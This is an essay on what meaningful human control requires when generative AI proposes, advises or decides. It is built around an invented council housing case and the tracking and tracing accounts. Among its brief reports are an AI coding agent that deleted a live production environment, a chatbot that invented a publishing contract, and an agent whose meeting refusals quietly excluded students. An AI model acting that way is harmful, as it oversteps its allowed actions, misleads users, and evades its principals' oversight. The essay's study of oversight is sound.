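# Delegating moral judgement and decisions to generative AI: what meaningful human control requires

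## What it means to let a system propose, advise or decide

Generative AI systems produce new text, plans, designs or actions on request, whereas older software mostly picked from a list written in advance. People ask them for product ideas, treatment plans and advice on what they ought to do. Some of these systems then carry out their own suggestions. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about how much of a decision stays with a person once a system has supplied the options, recommended one or acted. Engineers have worked on a version of this problem for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting AI agents by risk, traces it back to a ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea equipment.

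### Generating and scoring

Most generative systems that handle language are built around a large language model. Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, explains how developers build one. They split a vast body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, hide some of them, and adjust a neural network until it predicts the missing ones well. Then they train the model further on examples of helpful answers. Later, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict those picks, and the developers use its predictions to train the first model. The finished model composes an answer token by token rather than choosing from a list of permitted answers, so it can produce a plan that nobody has written down before, and nobody can read through its possible answers in advance.

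A model's ability to write text also lets it run other software, because people operate much software by typing commands. An AI agent is a generative system that plans a series of actions and carries them out with such tools, with little or no approval at each step. In 2024, Lazar thought agents were still too poor at planning to work unsupervised when the stakes were high. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes them as mainstream, though wide use doesn't prove that they are reliable.

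Scoring software works differently. Some English councils allocate social housing by points. Shelter's *Local authority allocation schemes* describes how applicants get points for each category of need, and often more for time spent waiting, with priority going to whoever has the most. Los Angeles has used something similar for homeless people. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) reports that staff gave each person a standard survey, and those who scored between 8 and 17 were placed in a queue for housing with support services, in order of score. Researchers and people working in homeless services have since found numerous problems with using the scores this way.

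A scoring rule can produce a bad ranking even when every fact it uses is correct. *Certifying Priority in Evidence-Based Allocation* (2026) describes a hypothetical rule that gives housing applicants two points for a disability, two for homelessness, one for being a veteran, one for family status, and two for having no bad tenancy record. If three applicants have clean records, and one is disabled, one is homeless, and one is a veteran with a family, each scores four and the rule ranks them equally. Changing the weights would break this tie, but no single score can place every disabled applicant above every non-disabled one and also every homeless applicant above everyone with a home. A disabled person with a home and a homeless person without a disability would each have to outrank the other. Setting aside some housing units for each group solves this problem.

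Still, anyone can find that fault by reading the rule. The people who wrote it set the criteria in advance, and it applies them to every applicant. A generative system asked for a fair way to share out flats will produce the criteria along with the ranking, and may well produce different criteria if asked again tomorrow.

### An invented example: 25 flats and 40 families

Suppose a housing officer at an English council has 25 flats to let and 40 families waiting for them. She gives a generative system the families' records and a description of the flats, and asks for 20 allocation schemes with a short argument for each. Most resemble what the council has done before. One would let families swap offers with each other before they sign. This is a novel option, meaning one that had not occurred to the people deciding.

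Scheme 1, at the top of the list, does better than the others on waiting time. It houses the families with the longest recorded waits, and it resets a family's recorded wait to zero whenever the family turns down an offer. In eight of the 40 families the applicant is disabled, and most of those eight have short recorded waits because they have turned down flats with stairs and no lift. Although its rules don't mention disability, Scheme 1 houses two of the eight, compared with 23 of the other 32.

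A system proposes when it presents a person with possible courses of action. It advises when it singles out one of them as right or best, and it decides when its choice takes effect without a person making one. The same model can do all three, depending on how people set it up. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on language models in human decision-making and sorted the uses into 17 roles. Generating alternative perspectives is roughly proposing, and giving a second opinion is advising. Other roles fit less neatly, such as the "formalizer", which turns a loose problem into variables and constraints before any option exists. Only two papers fell under the role in which the instructions forbid the model to give a definite decision. The review excluded systems that bypass people altogether, so its counts don't measure how common full delegation is.

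*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) is more useful on that end of the range. It describes five roles for the user. An operator directs the work and asks the agent for help, a collaborator plans and works alongside it, and a consultant supplies preferences and expertise while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when a risky step needs approval, and an observer can only watch. The paper's main claim is that the developer chooses the level of autonomy, whatever the agent's capability, because even a very capable agent can be required to ask before each step. The council could buy one model and set it up as anything from a drafting aid to a letting agent.

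At the high end, a person states a goal and some constraints, and the system works out the means. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives the example of a driverless taxi, whose passenger could never specify every action of the journey, and adds that this autonomy reduces human control. But the officer's request for 20 schemes already has this form, because she named a goal and some limits and the system filled in the rest.

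### How a list becomes a decision

There are about 40 billion ways to choose 25 families out of 40, before anyone matches a family to a flat. The officer saw the results of 20 rules. Picking one set of families from 40 billion takes about 35 yes-or-no questions, and choosing among 20 results answers fewer than five of them. This comparison overstates the system's part, because nearly all of those sets are silly and no competent officer would have considered them. Still, the officer was not the one who ruled them out.

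Political scientists have long seen this stage as a source of power. E. E. Schattschneider ranked defining the alternatives above every other instrument of power (cited in Mallinson, 2024, *PUBPL 304*). Baumgartner, in *Agenda Setting in Comparative Perspective*, describes how Schattschneider, and later Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, drew attention to the issues that people in power keep off the agenda. They had in mind people with interests to protect, but a gap in a model's list may have no motive behind it, so the officer has less reason to look for the gap.

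The order and wording of options can also influence what people choose, according to earlier research cited in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations* (2026). *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) applies to AI advice Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's finding that people can reverse their preference between the same two outcomes when the description changes from gains to losses. For example, the same fact about Scheme 1 can be written as "houses a quarter of disabled applicants" or "leaves three quarters of disabled applicants waiting". The system's summary may use one of these descriptions, but it will more likely use neither.

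The design of the screen also affects who decides. *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (2026) observes that in tutoring software, prominent hint buttons and hints that appear by default after repeated errors shift effective control towards accepting the system's help. Options outside the software, such as asking a teacher, do not appear on the screen. The officer's software might likewise have a button for applying Scheme 1 but none for telephoning an occupational therapist.

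A longer list may not help. *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (2025) reports a study in which engineering designers judged less well when they faced a large number of options. It recommends showing fewer at once, citing a limit of around seven from research on working memory. The officer's 20 schemes far exceed that limit, but it concerns what people can hold in mind, and she has the schemes on paper. Lack of time may be a bigger problem. *Too Late to Prune* (2026) argues that once options are easy to produce, the scarce thing is the work of comparing and discarding them, and that a team which receives new options after it has closed its search tends to keep them without comparing them. Part of that argument depends on teams expecting credit for every proposal they submit, which a housing officer does not, but the shortage of time still applies to her. At ten minutes a scheme, a fair reading of 20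 takes more than three hours, and an officer with one hour will read the top few.

An essay in E-International Relations (2022) describes how military staff officers identify in advance when a commander will have to decide, and usually list the courses of action open at each point. The commander makes the final choice, but it depends on these earlier steps, so an army that uses AI in them may have given up a good deal of control before the commander decides anything. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, goes further, arguing that the set of options is never neutral and that a person can have plenty to choose from but still lack real choice if a system has already settled which futures look realistic or responsible.

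People also write lists of options for one another, and a minister who picks from three options in a civil servant's memo is still thought to have decided something. A good list can also give the chooser more control over the decision. MIT Sloan's *What is intelligent choice architecture?* describes systems that change the options managers see and explain the trade-offs, and presents this as a way to find opportunities that ordinary recommendation software misses. Its evidence comes from interviews with senior leaders, which are a better guide to what those leaders see in the technology than to how it affects their judgement. The comparison with the memo is the stronger argument, but a civil servant differs from a model because the minister can question the civil servant, who has duties of their own and can be dismissed. The officer can question the model too, but its explanation is more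 generated text, and many of the papers that Chappidi and colleagues reviewed never checked whether a model's explanation matched how it had reached its answer.

### Delegating, deferring and answering for the result

To delegate is to let someone or something else make a choice, or carry it out, for you. The officer delegates drafting when she asks for the schemes. If she picks a scheme herself and an agent sends the offer letters, she has delegated carrying out the choice. If the agent applies whichever scheme comes top, she has delegated the choice. The council has delegated the job to her, which makes it her principal, the body she acts for. The system therefore acts for the council too.

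To defer is to adopt a judgement because of who or what gave it, not because of the reasons offered. An officer who chooses Scheme 1 because the system ranked it first has deferred, even though she signed the form herself. If she reads the case for Scheme 1, checks it against the families' files and agrees, she has not deferred, although the result is the same. She can also delegate without deferring, as when she hands over the posting of letters, and she can defer completely while keeping all her formal powers.

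Philosophers mostly use "responsibility" here to mean being properly open to blame or credit for an outcome because of what one did, knew and could control. It is doubtful that the officer is responsible in this sense if the clock rule was buried in Scheme 1 and she had only an hour to read it. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when harm is done and nobody meets the usual conditions for responsibility. People can also deflect responsibility by saying "the model decided", and an article on AIhub warns that describing a system's functional independence as moral agency makes such deflection easier.

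Accountability is a standing obligation. The officer and the council must explain the allocation to auditors, councillors or a court, and face consequences for it, even if nobody has settled whether she was to blame. Answerability means owing the people affected an explanation that gives reasons, whether or not one is at fault. Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong whose chatbot praised his poems, invented a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and sent him to a meeting that never took place. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation. A disabled applicant who loses out under Scheme 1 is also owed an explanation, and "it scored best on waiting time" would not be enough.

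### What makes an output unacceptable

An output may be unlawful, and Scheme 1 could fail all of the following tests. Section 166A of the Housing Act 1996 requires English councils to give reasonable preference to several groups, including people who need to move on medical or welfare grounds, which include grounds relating to a disability. The Equality Act 2010 adds three more tests. Section 19 prohibits indirect discrimination, which occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts disabled people, including the person complaining, at a particular disadvantage, unless the council can show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Section 15 allows the same defence and covers unfavourable treatment because of something that arises from a person's disability, such as their refusal of a flat they cannot climb to. Section 20 requires reasonable steps to avoid putting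 disabled people at a substantial disadvantage.

It could also survive a challenge, because the courts expect evidence of the disadvantage and will consider a justification for it. Solicitors Journal's *RR v London Borough of Enfield* reports a failed challenge by a refugee caring for his disabled wife. Enfield gave him 200 points for being homeless, and its scheme barred homeless applicants from getting certain additional points. According to Casemine, he needed evidence that the bar made homeless households with a disabled member wait longer than homeless households without one.

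An earlier case shows that an organisation's own assessment may miss discrimination. Local Government Lawyer reports that Ealing council's assessment found no evidence that its priority for working households would discriminate. According to Garden Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal guidance on requirements of lawful allocation scheme*, the Court of Appeal held that the priority did give rise to indirect discrimination, but still reversed the ruling against the council.

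So the officer cannot tell from the wording of Scheme 1 whether it is lawful. She has to count who gets a flat, and even then the choice of measure matters. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which only 5% of people in homeless shelters receive housing. Refugees appear to have a 26% higher chance than others, but the absolute difference is small. In Scheme 1, the difference is large in both relative and absolute terms, since it houses 25% of disabled applicants and 72% of the rest.

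An output may also wrong someone without breaking any law. Suppose the officer had promised a ground-floor flat to one family, and a lawful scheme gives it to another. The first family has a fair complaint against her, however short the average wait is under the scheme.

The result may also be impossible to undo. Once 25 families have moved in, the council cannot correct a mistake without evicting someone, and it cannot give back months of waiting to the families it passed over. Agents leave people less time to reconsider. Gardhouse and Oueslati cite an Amazon coding agent that deleted a live production environment in December 2025. Almost every letting is hard to reverse, so irreversibility alone does not make a choice wrong. But it does mean that the council has to catch errors beforehand that it could otherwise have tolerated and repaired.

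The officer has good reason to want the 20 schemes. On her own, she might never have thought of letting families swap offers, which could serve the disabled applicants better than anything the council has tried. But she could also sign off Scheme 1 in five minutes without reading the other 19. When does a wider list leave the decision with her?

Philosophical arguments come first. They cover what meaningful human control requires, how people can set limits in advance, and whether people should defer to a system on moral questions. Meaningful human control requires, roughly, that a system's conduct follows the relevant human reasons and that some person can properly bear responsibility for it. Experiments on AI-generated options, moral advice and delegated tasks come next, followed by records of real use, reported incidents, laws and military policies.

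## Philosophical accounts of meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which, once launched, pick and attack targets without further human input. In 2013 Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group, called on the UK government to regulate such weapons, with a focus on "meaningful human control over individual attacks" (Wood, 2026). Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit Article 36 with putting human control at the centre of the discussion. By 2014 the idea had become a main theme of United Nations talks, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025).

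Article 36 started from the premise that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control. Its second premise was that a person who presses "fire" because a computer has signalled a target, without clearly understanding the situation, does not have meaningful control. That person is in much the same position as the housing officer who signs off Scheme 1 in five minutes. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* similarly criticises armies that require only an operator "in the kill chain", since operators may have little information, little time and a display that inclines them towards one answer.

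However, Article 36 said little about what would be enough. Five years later, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) found that policymakers and engineers still had no detailed theory to work from. Their paper, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out to supply one drawn from the philosophy of free will.

### Guidance control

Philosophers have long argued over whether people can be responsible for their actions if those actions, like everything else, have causes. Compatibilists think they can. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven prefer a compatibilist theory partly because, if responsibility required a special human power to escape causes, handing any part of a decision to a machine would seem to destroy responsibility. Compatibilists look instead at the process that led to the action, which can include a machine.

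They chose John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 account of guidance control. On this account, a person is responsible for an action only if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own.

A process responds to reasons if, in a wide enough range of circumstances, it would lead the person to recognise strong reasons to act differently and to act on them. Someone with agoraphobia may see a stranger in the street who needs help, agree that they ought to go out, and still stay indoors, because their fear produces the same behaviour however good the reasons against it. The theory concerns a disposition of the process that actually operated, just as fragility is a disposition of a glass even if nobody ever drops it. It doesn't require that the person could have changed the circumstances.

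A process is a person's own if they have taken responsibility for it. This means they see that their decisions affect the world and that other people may react to them morally because of those effects, and they have good evidence for both beliefs. A man who settles an important question by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, because he knew what he was relying on. A brainwashed person's behaviour may still respond to reasons, but the reasons belong to whoever did the brainwashing.

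Fischer and Ravizza's account concerns a single mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the decision-making process to include software, equipment and the people who design and use them. In the housing case, the "system" comprises the officer, the model, the screen and the council's rules. Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions become tracking and tracing.

### Tracking

Tracking is adapted from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain it with a story about a tennis fan who is watching Federer beat Nadal in a Wimbledon final. She leaves to get coffee, returns to see Federer serving for the match, and switches off, sure that he is champion. But it had started to rain while she was away, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final between the same players. Federer then wins the real match as well. Her belief is true and she has good evidence for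 it, but most people would deny that she knows it, because she would have believed the same thing if he had lost. For her belief to count as knowledge, Nozick required that she would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false.

The same pair of conditionals works for actions. Let R be a reason and A the action it calls for. A system tracks R when both of these hold:

- If R were present, the system would do A.
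- If R were absent, the system would not do A.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond demonstrably and verifiably to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however much software or machinery separates the person from the result. The system must also follow the facts. If a record wrongly shows that a building has a lift, for example, nobody can properly act on a reason that depends on whether it has one.

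A good record does not prove that the conditionals hold, because they cover cases that never happened. One image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but it relied on the snow in the background, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Tracking does not require perfection, however. A probabilistic system can pass if it is reliable enough for its purpose, although somebody has to decide how reliable that is.

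Let R be the fact that a family turned down a flat because one of them cannot climb stairs, and let A be keeping the family's recorded wait. Scheme 1 resets the wait whether or not R is present. If R is absent, and the family just disliked the area, the reset may be harsh, but it satisfies the second conditional. If R is present, the reset violates the first conditional, so Scheme 1 fails.

### Tracing

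Drunk driving is a familiar example of tracing. A driver who causes a crash may have been too drunk to control the car, but people still hold him responsible because he chose earlier to drink, knowing that he would drive. Responsibility for the crash traces back to that choice. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to many people and machines. Their tracing condition holds when at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system meets both of these requirements:

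- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may properly react to them morally because of those effects and the role they occupy.

Tracing requires the same person to understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Suppose that programmers know exactly where a weapon fails but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while commanders accept that they will answer for it but think the weapon works better than it does. Tracing fails even though everyone is acting in good faith and the two groups together have all the understanding needed, because neither group meets both conditions.

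Some of people's responsibilities arise before an emergency. Pilots normally defer to a collision avoidance system in a split-second emergency, though they can override it. A pilot who boards without checking whether the cockpit will let her do what she ought to do may be to blame if something goes wrong later, even if she can do nothing by then. But she cannot inspect every component herself, and if engineers or mechanics failed in their duties, responsibility may trace back to them. Designers therefore have a duty to make the pilot's checks possible.

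Whether the housing officer meets the condition depends on whether she was "in a position to understand" Scheme 1 when she had an hour for 20 schemes. In one sense she was, because the rule that resets the waits was on the page. However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list of six things a general would need to assess before deploying an autonomous weapon, from its explosive power to whether the enemy could tamper with its software. They conclude that nobody can assume commanders will manage this just because procedure requires it. By that standard, an hour is probably too little for 20 schemes, and the council that allowed only an hour shares the fault.

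### Passing one condition and failing the other

Suppose instead that the officer understands Scheme 1. She runs it against the 40 files and sees that it houses two of the eight disabled applicants. She knows the applicants could hold her to account, but she signs anyway because the flats have stood empty for a month. The tracing condition is met, but the tracking condition is not if the relevant reasons include the council's duties to disabled people.

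If the relevant reasons are the officer's own, though, the tracking condition is met too, since she wanted the flats full and Scheme 1 fills them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept a similar result. They describe a commander who uses a weapon in an unlawful attack because it cannot comply with the laws of war, and they say that the weapon is under meaningful human control and the commander is culpable. Such control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. Their definition requires only that the reasons be human, without specifying whose, so two people who agree on every fact about Scheme 1 can still disagree about whether it is under control.

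A system can also pass tracking but fail tracing. Suppose the council replaces Scheme 1 with an agent that reads each family's refusal letter and keeps their place in the queue if the flat had no lift. The supplier's engineers know that the agent sometimes misreads handwritten letters, but they consider lettings the council's responsibility. The officer knows that she is responsible for lettings, but believes that the agent reads every letter correctly. The agent may treat all eight disabled applicants properly this month, but when it eventually misreads a letter, no single person will have both understood the weakness and expected to answer for it.

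### Reasons close to an action and behind it

A housing officer wants to fill Flat 12 by Friday, let all 25 flats this month, and treat the families fairly. Mecacci and Santoni De Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, order such reasons by how closely they bear on what a system does. Proximal reasons, such as the intention to brake now, are narrow in content and close in time to a single action. Distal reasons, such as the plan for a journey, a traffic norm or the value of safety, are broader and further from the action in time. *A gap between reasons for skilled use of BCI speech devices* illustrates their account with a driver who steers in order to overtake, and overtakes in order to get home.

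*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a self-driving car to show that proximal tracking can be faultless while distal tracking fails. The car may brake for every pedestrian and merge smoothly, but drive in a way that takes no account of its owner's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, an AI agent letting flats could fill each one quickly with a family that fits it, while the month's lettings as a whole leave six of the eight disabled applicants waiting. An inspector who checked each letting separately might not notice the problem.

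*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) sets out a simple rule that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest for when reasons conflict. The system should act on the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In their example, Lucy asks to drive her automated car by hand, and the car lets her. A few minutes later she fails to slow down for an obstruction, and the car takes over, because safety is the more distal reason and her wish to drive cannot override it.

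The rule works well for Lucy, but taken literally it makes changing one's mind hard. If she had told the car to get her home by six and then wanted to stop for coffee, the car would follow the older, broader plan. Wanting coffee could count as a new plan, but the rule gives the car no way to tell a new plan from a passing whim. The rule also doesn't help where, as Kozlovski argues, the reasons leave neither option better than the other.

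### Whose reasons, and which ones

Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, the considerations people actually act on, from normative reasons, which count for or against an action whether or not anyone notices them. People often act for bad reasons. For example, an officer may prefer the shortest scheme because she wants to leave at five. A system that learned to rank short schemes first would track her motivating reason perfectly.

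*Reasons for meaningful human control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) argues that tracking has to concern normative reasons. As *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* summarises the argument, the link between tracking and responsibility comes from theories about responding to normative reasons, which are facts. The people who tried to put tracking into practice instead had systems track intentions and plans, which are states of mind. If they continue to do so, they no longer have grounds for claiming that tracking makes anyone responsible.

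Kozlovski objects with the example of a gambling addict who tells his automated car to take him to a casino, where he intends to gamble away his child's college fund. He has no good reason to go, so a car that responded only to good reasons would refuse. Most people would find that objectionable, though they would be glad if the car refused a vengeful order to run over a neighbour's flower bed. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2023), in *Meaningful human control*, propose an explicit "moral operational design domain", which helps with this problem. Engineers already specify the conditions in which an automated car may operate, such as certain roads or weather, and the proposal would add moral limits. The specification could keep the car off lawns except in an emergency and leave the choice of destination to the passenger. This answers the gambler case fairly well, but it requires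 somebody to decide in advance which good reasons the car should disregard.

Veluwenkamp's own worry is more serious. On some moral theories, including many versions of consequentialism, normative reasons are agent-neutral, meaning they are the same for everyone. If it would be better for a disabled family to have a flat with a lift, that is a reason for the officer, the mayor and a stranger in another town. An agent that responds to it tracks the reasons of all three equally, so tracking cannot help show who is responsible, as it was supposed to. Veluwenkamp concludes that if tracking plays an important part in assigning responsibility, the framework is incompatible with these theories.

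Baum and colleagues reply that roles tie the reasons to a person. They draw on the philosopher Michael Hardimon, who holds that people acquire obligations from their positions without having chosen each one. A confidentiality rule might rest on reasons that any decent person has, but it binds a particular researcher as a member of her institution. Similarly, anyone may have some reason to help a disabled family, but only the officer and the council have the job of weighing that family's need against 39 others for these 25 flats, so the reasons the system tracks are theirs.

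The reply succeeds for the council, but it limits the theory to cases in which someone has a role, a restriction that Baum and colleagues accept. A person who asks a chatbot whether to report a friend to the police has at most the role of a friend, which has no formally defined duties. The reply also makes tracking less important than its defenders first claimed. If the role determines who should answer, the officer would be the right person to ask even if the agent had not tracked her reasons. Tracking then shows whether her reasons had any effect on what happened, which still matters a great deal to the families.

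### Does the phrase mean anything definite?

Some critics doubt that "meaningful human control" names a single idea. Liu and Xu describe a word-by-word analysis that finds several possible readings of each word. "Meaningful" may describe the control, or the people who have it, so that, for example, only a trained radiologist could control an X-ray system. It may also refer to whatever is meaningful in life, such as judgements of beauty or worth. "Human" could mean the operator, the designer, the government or the person affected. "Control" could cover a model's training data, its inputs, its outputs or the decision to use it at all.

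Whether the council has meaningful human control depends on which reading of the term we use. The officer controls which scheme she signs, but not how the developers trained the model. The council can stop using the model at any time. A disabled applicant controls none of these things, although she is the person most affected. Medical researchers have not settled on one reading either. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, a review of that literature, found no consistent picture of which conditions are essential, although 17 of its records mentioned tracing and 12 tracking.

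Kozlovski points out that the framework is deliberately vague about what it takes to "understand" a system, so that people can adapt it to cars, clinics and weapons. That is reasonable for a designer starting a project, but less so for an auditor reviewing the result, because a council could pick whichever reading it already satisfies. A sensible remedy is to make the council write down, before anyone tests the system, whose reasons the system should follow, for which outputs, and who is meant to understand it.

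According to Wood, the United Nations experts on autonomous weapons now speak of "context-appropriate human judgment and control" instead of "meaningful human control", probably because some states thought the older phrase had become too political. The new phrase does not seem more definite.

### Is it a ban in disguise?

Wood instead objects that requiring people to control each individual attack amounts to a disguised ban on weapons that select their own targets after launch. Campaigners present control as a condition for using autonomous weapons, but on this reading no such weapon could meet it, and Human Rights Watch has at times said openly that only a ban could guarantee meaningful control. The requirement would also rule out systems that few people object to, such as the anti-missile defences that armed forces have used for decades and that have to fire faster than a person can react.

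Wood instead proposes control through limits that people set beforehand. For example, an anti-tank weapon might be able to tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when enemy tanks are likely to be out and farmers are not. She cannot influence the weapon after launch, but on Wood's view she controls it because she has determined what it can hit.

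Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control need not be close in time or space, so their account is not a ban in this sense. But they conclude that current autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition, because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to everything morally relevant on a battlefield. Wood thinks this standard is too demanding. He describes a thermostat set to keep his office at 72°F. A colleague with a medical condition is coming, and a cold room could make him ill. The thermostat cannot respond to that reason, and a smart one that lowers the heating because Wood is wearing a thick sweater would make things worse. Wood argues that the thermostat is still under his control, and that he is at fault if he forgot about his colleague.

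A defender of tracking can answer that the system includes Wood, who could have changed the setting that morning. On that view, the thermostat and its owner can together respond to the colleague's illness, and the disagreement is largely about what counts as part of the system. The remaining difference is one of emphasis. Tracking requires designers to build systems that respond to reasons, or to arrange the surroundings so that hard cases do not arise, for example by giving automated cars lanes without cyclists. Wood asks users to know a device's limits and stay within them.

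Wood's argument is strongest where the limits are few and known. A commander can list what an anti-tank weapon might mistake for a tank. Wood assumes that people have ultimate control over a system's programs, which rules out systems that learn while in use, and he thinks responsible use requires narrow limits on time and place. An AI agent with an email account and a web browser has no equivalent of a five-mile range. The council can restrict the agent's tools, perhaps by letting it draft offers but not send them, yet the agent can still write almost anything in a draft. Wood also distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems onto which people offload it. On a natural reading, an officer extends her will if she chooses a scheme and has an agent send the letters, but offloads it if she lets the agent choose the scheme.

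### Attempts to measure control

Neither tracking nor tracing has a unit of measurement. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree: a car scores higher when its behaviour follows its controllers' reasons more closely. Driving is possibly the field with the most applied work outside weapons, according to *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, and it is the subject of Suryana's (2026) dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*. The car industry's scale from level 0 to level 5 measures how much of the driving the software does, not tracking, so a level 4 car could follow its passenger's reasons better or worse than a level 2 car.

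The proximity scale is easier to use. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* applies it to robots, with values at the distal end, followed by norms, plans and intentions. For example, the plan to rescue all the victims is more distal than the intention to hand a particular decision back to a person. The scale only orders reasons, so it does not show how far a robot follows them.

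The conditionals could be used to measure how much the agent that reads refusal letters responds to the reason given. A tester could run one family's file 100 times with a letter that reads "we refused because there is no lift", then 100 times with one that reads "we refused because we don't like the area". Repeated runs are needed because a generative system may treat the same file differently each time. If the agent keeps the family's place in 92 runs with the first letter and 10 with the second, its behaviour depends heavily on the reason.

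The council should report both figures, not just the difference between them (here 82), because agents that make different mistakes can have the same difference. An agent that scored 60 and 0 would have the same gap as one that scored 100 and 40. The first would move a disabled family down the queue for refusing a flat because of its stairs in 40 runs out of 100. The second would never do that, but in 40 runs out of 100 it would let people keep their place after refusing a flat on a whim. The council should decide which mistake it minds more.

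Tracing needs a different method because it concerns what people understand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call for psychological research into whether drivers are in practice able and motivated to do their part when needed. The council could start by asking the officer and the supplier's engineers separately what the agent gets wrong and who answers for it. If the officer cannot name the agent's weaknesses and the engineers say the officer answers for its mistakes, the problem is clear without a measurement scale.

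### Reasons about an option nobody had considered

The letter test works because somebody already knew that lifts matter. The scheme that lets families swap offers is a harder case because it was new to everyone at the council, and it is unclear whether a system can track the reasons for and against it.

If tracking concerned only motivating reasons, there would be almost nothing to track, since no one had formed any intention about swaps. But a normative reason can exist before anyone notices it. Under an unrestricted swap scheme, a family with little English might give up a good flat under pressure from a neighbour, or a ground-floor flat might go from a family who needs it to one who likes the garden. These risks counted against such a scheme before anyone had thought of it. Veluwenkamp's requirement causes problems elsewhere, but without it tracking could hardly apply to novel options.

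Distal reasons carry over to new options better than proximal ones. The council's duty to disabled applicants already covers swaps, but no one could give an instruction about swapping Flat 12 before thinking of that swap. An agent that followed the duty might limit swaps of ground-floor flats to families who need them.

To verify this by running the letter test on the swap scheme, someone has to alter the fact that matters, but nobody would write a file about a family under pressure from a neighbour unless they had already thought of that danger. So the conditionals could hold without the council being able to demonstrate it, even though the original definition requires it to. Kuilman (2025), in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, thinks this problem of relevance affects the whole framework, because designers cannot know in advance every detail, value and person that a system ought to take into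 account. He also argues that the usual tests for tracing work badly for "unknown unknowns". A person can hardly understand effects that nobody has thought to look for. Part of his answer is to let people contest a system throughout its life, so that reasons the designers missed can still change it.

If the system only proposes the swap, the officer can first telephone a few families and ask what might go wrong. Whatever she learns can change the outcome, and that counts towards tracking. If an agent instead emails all 40 families to tell them that they may swap, they can raise the same reasons only by complaining afterwards.

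Control can also fail at the proposal stage, because the conditionals apply to the list of schemes as well as to the officer's choice. Suppose one child among the 40 families needs to live near a hospital. If the 20 schemes would have been the same without the child's illness, the list did not track that reason, however carefully the officer then chose from it.

Baum and colleagues propose setting limits in advance, and they include novelty among the conditions under which an agent should hand a decision back to a person. The council's agent would therefore stop and ask before acting on anything like the swap. But the agent can only compare the swap with the council's past schemes. The files do not record what the officer has already thought of, so the agent cannot determine whether the idea is new to her.

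## Setting limits in advance and answering for the outcome

If the agent has to ask for approval before every step, the council need not rely on it to recognise a new idea. Approving each step would be tedious but possible with 25 flats, though many agents take far more steps than anyone could approve.

### Why approving every step fails

Baum and colleagues describe a "secretary agent" that manages a research group leader's work mail. It sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines minor requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour. If she spent a minute checking each of 30 items an hour, checking would take half her day, and she might as well answer much of the mail herself. She would probably also check badly, because people's attention drifts when they watch a machine that is usually right.

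The difficulty is older than AI agents. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) discussed learning machines, including one that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Matthias observed that nobody would need the machine if an expert could check every diagnosis.

The researcher could instead leave the agent alone and check the totals every Friday. Suppose that in one week it declined 13 of 30 meeting requests, including nine of the 12 from her students. In Baum and colleagues' version of the example, every refusal is defensible, perhaps because the slot was taken or the topic was minor. Students lose out because they tend to ask at short notice, when journalists and collaborators already have the slots. The researcher regards mentoring as one of her main duties and would never have accepted this pattern, but she couldn't see it in any single refusal or in the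 Friday total, which seems reasonable for a busy person. She would have to count the students' requests separately, and by then the students would already have missed their meetings.

Reactive oversight means checking and correcting a system while it acts or afterwards. Baum and colleagues want to keep it but add anticipatory oversight, in which the principal sets the agent's purposes, limits and stopping points before it acts and revises them afterwards. They draw on Sheridan's account of supervising automated machinery, in which the supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the computer, monitors the work, intervenes if necessary, and learns from the result. As the machinery does more by itself, monitoring gets harder, and more of the supervisor's useful work comes before and after the run.

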